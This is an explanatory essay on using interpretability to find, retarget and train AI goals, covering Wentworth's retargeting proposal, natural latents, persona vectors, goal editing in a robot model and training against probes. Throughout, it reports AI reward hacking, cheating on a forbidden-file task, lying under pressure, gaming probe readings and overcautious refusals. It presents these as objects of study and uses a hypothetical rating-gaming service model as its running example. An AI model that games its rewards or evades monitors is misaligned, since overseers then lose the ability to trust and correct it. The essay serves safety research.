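Colognese's plan for reading goals requires much more than this, because overseers would have to find all of a system's objectives before it achieved any of them. The change of priorities suggests that neither team expects such a reading soon enough to rely on it, though it isn't evidence that one is impossible. With the tools these teams now favour, the telephone company might learn that its model was hiding something on Tuesday's call, and stop it, without learning the model's goal.

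## Can a system's goal be pointed at a concept it already has?

If overseers could read a model's concepts well enough, they might use one of them as its goal. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the model's own concept of the intended target.
2. Find the process inside the model that searches for plans.
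3. Rewire that process so that the concept becomes its goal.

Suppose the telephone company's model plans its replies to get fives. It probably also has some concept of a person's welfare, because it was trained on so much text about people whose lives went well or badly. The engineers would find that concept and connect it to the planner in place of the rating, without having to define or measure welfare.

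Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same useful summaries of the world. If so, a model is likely to have concepts close to ours. The second assumption is that training produces a *general-purpose search*, a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it.

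If both assumptions hold, Wentworth thinks his strategy eliminates the inner alignment problem, because developers set the goal themselves. They would still have to choose the target, and he would not yet trust the method with a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values". He expects developers to build the target from several concepts rather than find a single one that fits. He also expects them to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed planner can do harm. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his account of his research programme, still ends with retargeting the search.

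"Completely" seems too strong even on his assumptions. A model can have habits that its planner doesn't control, so the service model might keep flattering customers even after its planner starts aiming for their welfare.

### Is search too expensive?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems we should worry about will contain a search of this kind. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating those plans. If the service model only considers apologies, refunds and routers, a better rule for choosing between them won't lead it to test the cable outside.

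Wentworth replied that search doesn't require listing plans and checking each one. A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, uses a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, to decide where to look next. Shah answered that developers would then have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and that A* heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal.

Wentworth's answer was that a system can generate heuristics by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. In a maze, we can ignore the walls. A* gives each square that it might explore next a score:

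estimated length of route = steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

On a grid where a mouse can move in four directions, the shortest route without walls is easy to calculate:

estimated steps remaining = columns to the destination + rows to the destination

If the mouse is in column 1, row 1 and the cheese is in column 7, row 3, the estimate is 6 + 2 = 8. Walls can only make the real route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and this guarantees that A* finds a shortest route. To send the mouse to some water in column 2, row 6, we change the destination and the estimate becomes 1 + 5 = 6. The rule stays the same. (Wentworth uses straight-line distance, which works in the same way.)

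By contrast, a mouse that has memorised the number of steps to the cheese from each of 100 squares doesn't need to search, because it can always move to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. But its table is useless for finding the water. Training that rewards speed should favour the table if the cheese never moves. When the cheese and the walls vary, a table covering every arrangement soon becomes too big to memorise, which makes a general rule a much better option.

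### What happens when a chess engine gets a new goal?

Mark Xu, a co-author of the report on eliciting latent knowledge, made a similar objection using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Its search could in principle serve any goal, but much of its strength comes from heuristics for judging whether a position is likely to lead to a win and from tables of solved endgames. If the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics would not help and the tables would have to be recomputed. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

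Xu also compared quicksort, an efficient sorting method, with shuffling a list at random until it happens to be in order. For ten items, shuffling takes 3,628,800 attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. Xu meant to show how much a specialised method can gain. But quicksort will sort customers by surname or by the size of their bills, depending on which comparison we give it. The example arguably supports Wentworth's position, because quicksort is specialised for sorting but can be retargeted to any ordering.

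Wentworth thinks many heuristics depend on the environment but not the goal. For the service model, "check for a local outage before booking a visit" saves time whether its goal is fives or working lines, but "offer a voucher just before the survey" is useful only for getting fives.

Shah then asked which part of the system decides what to search for. Wentworth replied that a search can *call* itself, running again on smaller problems. To get a line working by tonight, the model looks for a way to get an engineer there, and to do that it looks for a gap in the rota. Wentworth proposed that developers leave these inner searches alone and change only the outermost call, where the model sets the overall goal. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in one that did. But he expected real systems to rely more on skills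 tuned to their training than on search.

They also disagreed about whether we could retarget an adult's search, even if we could edit their brain. Shah doubted it. Wentworth thought we could, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He pointed to a colleague who had been asked to do things as different as housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he conceded that most people seldom use this ability to pursue such varied goals and mostly act on ready-made answers.

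Wentworth is right that search can be both efficient and general, since relaxation can supply the heuristics. Xu is also right that a retargeted system would lose any skills specific to its old goal, and might be less competitive than systems that nobody had retargeted. One reader replied that this matters only if competition is intense, since a system that pursues a good goal inefficiently could still be good enough.

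The outermost call is harder to defend because it is a claim about what training produces. The evidence from small agents is not encouraging. Researchers could redirect the mouse by editing its activations, but they did not find a search that took the cheese as its input, and the agent in Craftax seemed to have separate weights for separate goals. Shah also pointed out that retargeting needs very good tools. An overseer who can tell only that a model is thinking about pathogens has a useful warning, but can't use it to set the model's goal.

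### When must two minds share a concept?

Two systems can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one system's variable must be recoverable from the other's. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ. They call Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
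- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can measure it in either of two distant parts of the gas, and once we know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one part doesn't help us predict how the molecules in the other part move.

Suppose two houses share a telephone cable. If the cable is cut, the records from either house show it, and the houses' other faults are unrelated. "The cable is cut" is then roughly a natural latent. If the engineers and the model make the same predictions about both houses, any variable the model uses to explain why their lines fail together must contain the engineers' concept. The theorem also shows that, without further assumptions, natural latents are the only concepts with this guarantee.

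The result tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one set of observations. If the cable is equally likely to be cut or intact, and one house's records identify its state correctly 99% of the time, about 0.08 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If a month of a customer's records identifies whether the customer is doing well or badly only 70% of the time, 0.88 bits remain, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. This proof wouldn't show that the model has a concept of welfare much like ours, though it might still have one, especially since it was trained on far more than telephone records.

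Wentworth and Lorell argue that different minds converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world roughly as their parents do, and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human-like mind, and these are closer than temperature to what we would want as a target.

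The theorem also doesn't help engineers find the concept in a network. Wentworth says the central question of how networks represent the structure of their environment is still open. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he argues that researchers too often assume that neurons, or directions among the activations, are the natural units of meaning, and that editing methods built on such assumptions don't work reliably.

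### What do our own concepts refer to?

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty on the human side, which is that people mostly value things in the world rather than what they see of them. They want distant strangers to be happy, not just to look happy in photographs. If an AI learns by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer, it may conclude that they don't mind a genocide that is kept out of the news.

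The AI should aim for the actual things a person values, but those things are variables in the person's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, while one that keeps its own, more accurate model may have no variable that corresponds to what the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the variables in a person's model.

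An earlier proposal, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), deals with an agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's utility function U assigns values to states in the old model, so the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)). When a new state has no exact match, the map can assign probabilities to old states.

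Suppose the telephone company's old model has two states, a good line worth 1 and a bad line worth 0. A new model adds a third state, in which calls connect after a delay. If the map φ treats a delayed line as 60% good and 40% bad, its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Whether the agent accepts delays or spends heavily to remove them depends on that 60%, which the old values don't determine. De Blanc wanted the structure of the two models to determine φ, regardless of how people had labeled the states.

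An approximate concept need not be a problem. Wentworth points out that if a stated goal is within ε of what we want for every outcome, the outcome that maximises it is within 2ε of the best available. If the service model's idea of welfare is never off by more than half a point out of ten, the outcome it chooses will be at most one point worse than the best. But if the concept is accurate almost everywhere and wrong by eight points in one strange case, a powerful search may well find that case and choose it.

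### A vague concept can sharpen in several ways

Jose, who worked with Colognese on reading objectives, raised a further problem in 2024. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask if animals have souls. We could explain that souls are not quite what matters and discuss theories of moral status and welfare, or we could just say yes or no to the question we think the altruist means to ask. Either way, we have to decide what the altruist's concept should become once they know more.

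Models learn concepts only as precisely as training requires, so a concept of welfare may be quite vague when engineers make it a model's goal. The retargeted model could behave well for some time. As it learned more, it could refine the concept in several ways, all consistent with how it had used the concept before, and it would have to choose among them without anyone to ask. Jose calls this the *pointer resolution problem*.

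Suppose the service model's concept of welfare covers working lines, fair bills and contented customers. Later it learns that people who spend less time on the phone at night sleep better. It might then refine welfare to mean helping people do what they choose, and keep their lines open, or to mean their health, and start finding reasons to cut off calls at midnight. Either could happen without anyone changing the goal. The problem is the same as in CoinRun, except that the ambiguity is now inside the concept, and an accurate reading on the day of the edit would not reveal it.

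Jose's remedy is retargeting throughout training, for instance by making the search's current target part of the reward signal. The model would then refine its concept of the target as it learned more about the world. Wentworth had also suggested retargeting during training, but mainly to stop a model from being misaligned before the edit. Jose acknowledges that developers would need a good specification of the target to train on, and that a weak proxy would be risky. Having the concept already in the model was supposed to spare them from writing that specification, so the remedy loses much of the original advantage.

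### Does steering with a model's own concepts change its goals?

Researchers can already use some of a language model's concepts to change its behaviour. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, patterns of activations for character traits such as sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of the trait and compares answers that show it with answers that don't:

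persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how strongly the vector is present.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to whole characters. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the model's usual helpful character. They defined the *assistant axis* as the average activations of that usual character minus the average across the roles.

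Models drifted away from the assistant end in conversations about their own consciousness and with emotionally vulnerable users. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call *activation capping*:

new h = h − v × min(position − floor, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and the position is how far h extends along v. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 8, nothing changes. In the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a malicious role, without reducing the model's scores on tests of ability.

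This is useful for safety, but the axis seems to measure which character the model is playing, not what that character wants. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, yet the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. Lu and colleagues leave a character's preferences and values to future work.

Other studies have mostly changed style and temperament. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers 36 stylistic preferences. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of two open models, found that both remained easy to steer towards sycophancy, sarcasm and exaggeration, but several personality changes that were easy to produce in one model were hard to produce in the other. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering raised a model's carelessness score by 81 points but its dependability score by only 0.2, because the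 latter was already near the maximum.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) comes closer to goals because it reports steering an agent that used tools. Before steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. An "autonomy" vector made it ask less and do more by itself, with effects of around one standard deviation. The paper describes the result as one axis of agency instead of five separate traits. A service model steered this way might book an engineer without asking first, but its goal could still be either to get the line working or to get a rating of five.

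Ward's conditions suggest blocking a model's usual route to an outcome and seeing whether it finds another, but none of these studies did this. A model steered towards honesty might sound more honest and still look for ways to raise its rating.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that ordinary training already does something like retargeting. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, developers are already pointing the model at a concept it has. But *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that the text contains no examples of a superintelligent assistant, so a much more capable model would have to extrapolate how one behaves, and might do so in ways that people would reject. This is a case of the pointer resolution problem in which the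 vague concept is "a good assistant".

### Redirecting a robot

A more direct test of changing a goal comes from robotics. OpenVLA is a model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied it on ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on the stove. All ten used the same simulated scene, so only the instruction determined the goal.

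Researchers calculated how a robot's activations changed, on average, when its instruction was switched from one task to another. They then added this average difference to the activations while the robot was working on the first task. When they added it at the words of the instruction in layer 8, the robot carried out the second task in 12 of 18 runs. In layers 12 to 20, neither fixed patterns like this one nor one-off replacements of activations redirected the robot in any of 158 runs.

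The later edits failed because the model writes each movement as several numbers, one after another. By layer 16, the first number depends mostly on activations at the end of the prompt, so an edit there changes that number. But the model can still draw on the unedited instruction when it produces the rest. At layer 24, replacing the activations for every number with those from a run on the other instruction worked in 15 of 18 runs. An overseer who edited a goal in only one of the places where a model represents it could easily conclude that the goal couldn't be changed.

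Unlike the persona experiments, this changed which outcome the system brought about. But the concept was crude. When Srivastava and Aqlan told the robot not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 79% of 120 runs, and a probe for its goal gave similar readings with and without the "not". The model seems to have represented the task that the instruction named rather than what the operator wanted.

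OpenVLA had also been trained on both tasks in each edit, so the robot may have switched between learned routines without planning for a new goal. When instructions combined familiar objects and places in new ways, the robot sometimes carried out a similar task from its training, and once put the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. The successful edits had roughly the same effect as changing the instruction. The telephone company can already switch its model from repairs to billing by changing the prompt, and the model's goal could be the rating in both jobs.

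## What happens when the reading becomes a training signal?

A reader is any tool that reports a model's goal from its activations. With a good reader, developers could train the right goal into a model by rewarding it whenever the reader reports that goal, instead of editing the goal directly. Jose's proposal for retargeting during training is one version of this.

The obvious objection is that a reader is a measurement function, like the telephone company's survey, and Goodhart's law applies inside a network too. Once the company trains on the reading "wants the customer's line to work", it might stop tracking the model's goal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that weighs both sides of training against chain-of-thought monitors, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

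Experiments partly support him, showing that models can learn to get a good reading without improving. How much this matters depends on how developers use the reading.

### Watching, choosing and training

The telephone company could use its reader in three ways:

- *Watching*: engineers read the model and investigate anything odd, but the reading never affects its weights.
- *Choosing*: they train several models without the reader, then discard those that it flags.
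- *Training*: the reading is part of the score, so every update pushes the model towards a better reading.

Suppose the company has 1,000 finished models, and 200 of them are bad because they aim for ratings at the customers' expense. The reader flags 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the company discards every flagged model, 20 bad ones and 760 good ones remain, so about 2.6% of the remaining models are bad.

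Now suppose the company had trained all 1,000 models on the reading, leaving 200 of them bad but cutting the reader's catch rate to 30%. Then 140 bad models would pass along with the 760 good ones, so about 16% of the models that pass would be bad.

The engineers could easily mistake this for progress, because the number of flagged models would fall from 220 to 100. It would also fall to 100 if training had fixed 141 of the 200 bad models and the reader still caught 90% of the rest. In that case, fewer than 1% of the models that passed would be bad. The company can't tell from the reader's output alone which has happened.

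*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a street quiz. If you stop people and ask them to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If a poster one street earlier announces the phrase and a prize of £1,000,000, anyone can look up the translation, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that someone speaks French. In the paper's numerical example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. Using the test to choose a model raises the chance that it is aligned from 10% to 50%. Training models to pass the test leaves that chance at 10% if the test is easy to get around.

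MacDermott accepts that real tests may be much worse. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as other models to pass, choosing a model that passes raises the chance that it is aligned to about 2%. Choosing preserves a reader's accuracy, but that accuracy may be low.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has run several of the main experiments on training with internal readings. In one, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, invent fewer facts. They could check its claims with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and web search, but this was too expensive to do throughout training. They therefore trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts, and used them like this:

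1. Gemma writes a long factual answer. One probe picks out the individual claims, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the researchers ask Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the response, and a probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the response has dealt with the error.
4. The reward is that estimate multiplied by marks for being readable and on topic.

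The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma inventing less. Another 13 came from claims it successfully corrected or withdrew, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while it was still writing, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the text, the reduction was 31%, and an untrained Gemma with the monitor and inserted corrections achieved about the same. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model and acting on the readings, which doesn't require training on them.

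The training had some effect of its own. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000. The reward probes identified good corrections equally well from the activations of the trained model and the frozen copy, although Prasad and colleagues warn that this might change with more training.

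Their probes read whether a claim is true and whether a correction works, which are properties of the text, not goals. The probes also learned from Gemini's labels, so they can inherit its errors, and Gemini graded the final results. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but any mistake that Gemini makes consistently could affect both the reward and the evaluation.

### Fixed and refitted probes

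Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as their only signal of good behaviour. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests and one, Qwen3-14B, that often lies under pressure. In its simplest form, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

Here z is the probe's score for a piece of the model's answer, which is positive if the probe classifies that piece as harmful or dishonest. A score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from the original on ordinary requests, and β sets its weight in the loss.

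When the probe was fixed, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who looked only at the loss would have thought they had solved the problem.

The researchers then refitted the probe after every update, using the same labelled examples but the current model's activations. This substantially reduced harmful answers. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, it raised Qwen's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

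A probe can penalise bad answers without specifying good ones. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. When someone asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were garbled. Training against dishonesty gave better results, and the answers stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the model challenged the premise.

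In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda expected regular refitting to make this kind of training more effective but worried that it would produce models that no probe could read. In these experiments, refitting did make the training more effective, and newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

However, developers were already relying on the original probe, not a new one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, repeated the harmlessness experiment and checked how well a probe fitted before training still worked afterwards. It compared two methods. In the one that Libon and colleagues used, each update adjusts the model's activations directly to improve the reading. In the other, a frozen copy of the model reads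 the answers, and the reading is used only as a reward. The last column shows how often the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Training method | Harmfulness (Mistral, Llama) | Safe questions answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Refitted probe, activations adjusted directly | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
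| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen copy made the models much safer and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models refused more harmless questions. It also didn't stop them from finding useless answers that scored well. After much longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which count as harmless.

Fel and colleagues also trained a model on a number game in which it could cheat by opening a file that the prompt told it not to read. Under ordinary training, the model was cheating in every attempt within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score for cheating from the reward almost eliminated this. On chess puzzles that were not part of the training, models trained this way opened a forbidden file at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 30% for the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive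 Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, similarly kept reward hacking near zero with a monitor they had prepared on an earlier checkpoint, even when they trained for twice as long.

### What a frozen copy cannot read

A frozen copy has a serious limitation for training on goals, because it processes only the trained model's text. Suppose one service model sends an engineer to get the line working, and another sends one to get a score of five. If they write the same words, the copy computes the same activations for both and gives them the same reward. That reward is still an outside score, though it is computed with interpretability tools, so it does not solve the CoinRun problem.

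Fel and colleagues also tried computing the reading from the model being trained, while still using it only as a reward. This preserved the original probe about as well as the frozen copy did. A goal reader used this way would read the right model, but the reward could only make some replies more likely than others, so it would favour a better goal only if the model already acted on that goal sometimes. That is plausible for a model with mixed motives, but less so for one that pursues high ratings in every conversation.

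### Reading the data before training on it

Developers can also apply a reader to their training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a public dataset with a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which concepts distinguished the preferred answers, and predicted that training would make the model express those concepts more. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed for groups of features across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompts.

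The audit showed that some of the examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after training on Dolci. To counter such effects, the researchers corrected the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s is an internal score for the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply from the service model has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 2, while a frank reply has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the flattering reply's reward to 3 and leaves the frank reply's at 4.

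Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this sort of correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse many more harmless ones. It worked less well for concepts that are closely linked to others. Many attempts to discourage bold text, for instance, also reduced tables and emojis. A heavy penalty on sycophancy only brought it back to roughly its level before training on Dolci, and the model's general abilities began to decline. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few clearly sycophantic answers for the method to work on.

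Fel and colleagues had more success with sycophancy by penalising how much a model *relies* on a concept. The version that worked best is roughly

reliance = (change in preference for a reply per unit of the concept) × (amount of the concept)

If a model's preference for a reply rises by 0.3 for each unit of agreement with the customer, and the reply contains 2 units, the model's reliance on agreement is 0.6. If the model represents the agreement but gives it no weight, the reliance is 0. The researchers added the square of the reliance to the training loss as a penalty. They measured sycophancy by how often the model gave up its answer to a factual question when the user objected. The penalty kept this rate close to its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the ability it gained from that training.

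Of the properties read in these experiments, reliance is the closest to a goal, because it concerns what influences a model's choices. The others are properties such as truthfulness, harmfulness, dishonesty or cheating. A service model whose choices did not depend at all on the expected rating would hardly be aiming for ratings of five. But the engineers would have to think to test for reliance on ratings, and a model that ignores ratings could still have some other bad aim.

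### Should developers train on internal readings?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training on interpretability readings "the most forbidden technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's final output and save their interpretability tools for detecting misbehavior. Otherwise, he argues, the tools will fail in the cases where developers most need them.

Nanda answers that all alignment training puts pressure on some proxy, so the question is which proxies to use. Some things may be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He doesn't know whether using internal readings to train the most advanced models would be good on balance, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research that could settle the question.

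Bronson Schoen, who worked on the metagaming study of o3, thinks this misses the main difference between training on behaviour and training on internals. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check. He also expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless somebody has shown that it damages monitoring, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read a network, and one may still work when another fails.

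So far the evidence favours Nanda on this point, since new probes worked even where the original had failed. But Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether this will hold for the largest models and training runs, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. New probes also need labelled examples. Researchers have plenty of harmful and harmless answers to train probes on, but almost no models with known goals, except those in which they planted a goal themselves, so I think Schoen's worry is stronger for goals.

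### Keeping a reader in reserve

Both sides can agree on keeping some goal-reading tools out of training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simply training against a probe tends to make the probe useless, and proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This split is also practical, because a training tool must use few enough resources to run constantly, while developers can put far more into one thorough examination before release. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful when held out of it.

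Suppose training on one reader cuts the number of bad models from 200 to 100 out of 1,000, and the telephone company then discards every model that a second reader flags. If the second reader still catches 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, 10 bad models and 855 good ones pass. The bad share is about 1.2%, compared with 2.6% when the company discarded flagged models without this training. But if the training also weakens the second reader so that it catches only 60% of the bad models, the bad share is about 4.5%. In this example, the training lowers the bad share only if the second reader still catches at least about 78% of the bad models.

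The company therefore needs to know how much the two readers' failures overlap. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. Developers could measure the overlap by training models with planted goals against one reader and testing how much worse the other readers perform.

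A reader reserved for testing also becomes a weaker safeguard if the company keeps changing its training until a model passes. Suppose every model the company produces is bad and the reader catches 90% of them. It will take ten attempts on average for one to pass, and the company will then release that bad model.

### Is an internal reading a better target than an outside score?

An internal reading is also a proxy, but it can be a better one if it detects a difference that the external score misses. Honesty is the most promising case, because a probe might detect whether a model believes what it says about a fault when a customer can't. Training against probes for dishonesty made Qwen contradict its own beliefs less often.

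The tool that reads the model has to be accurate before training starts. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments in which FAR AI used lie detectors to help choose which answers to reward. When the detectors caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. When the detectors caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest original, the models lied less than 25% of the time.

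No goal reader is close to that standard. Even with natural language autoencoders, the AI auditor usually missed the planted goal. Training on readings already seems worth trying for properties with plenty of labelled examples, such as harmfulness, if developers limit how far training can go and keep an independent reader out of it. The telephone company would do better to use its goal reader only to monitor models and choose between them. Training on such a weak reader would probably teach the model little about what to aim for, and could make the reader useless for choosing between models with the same survey score.
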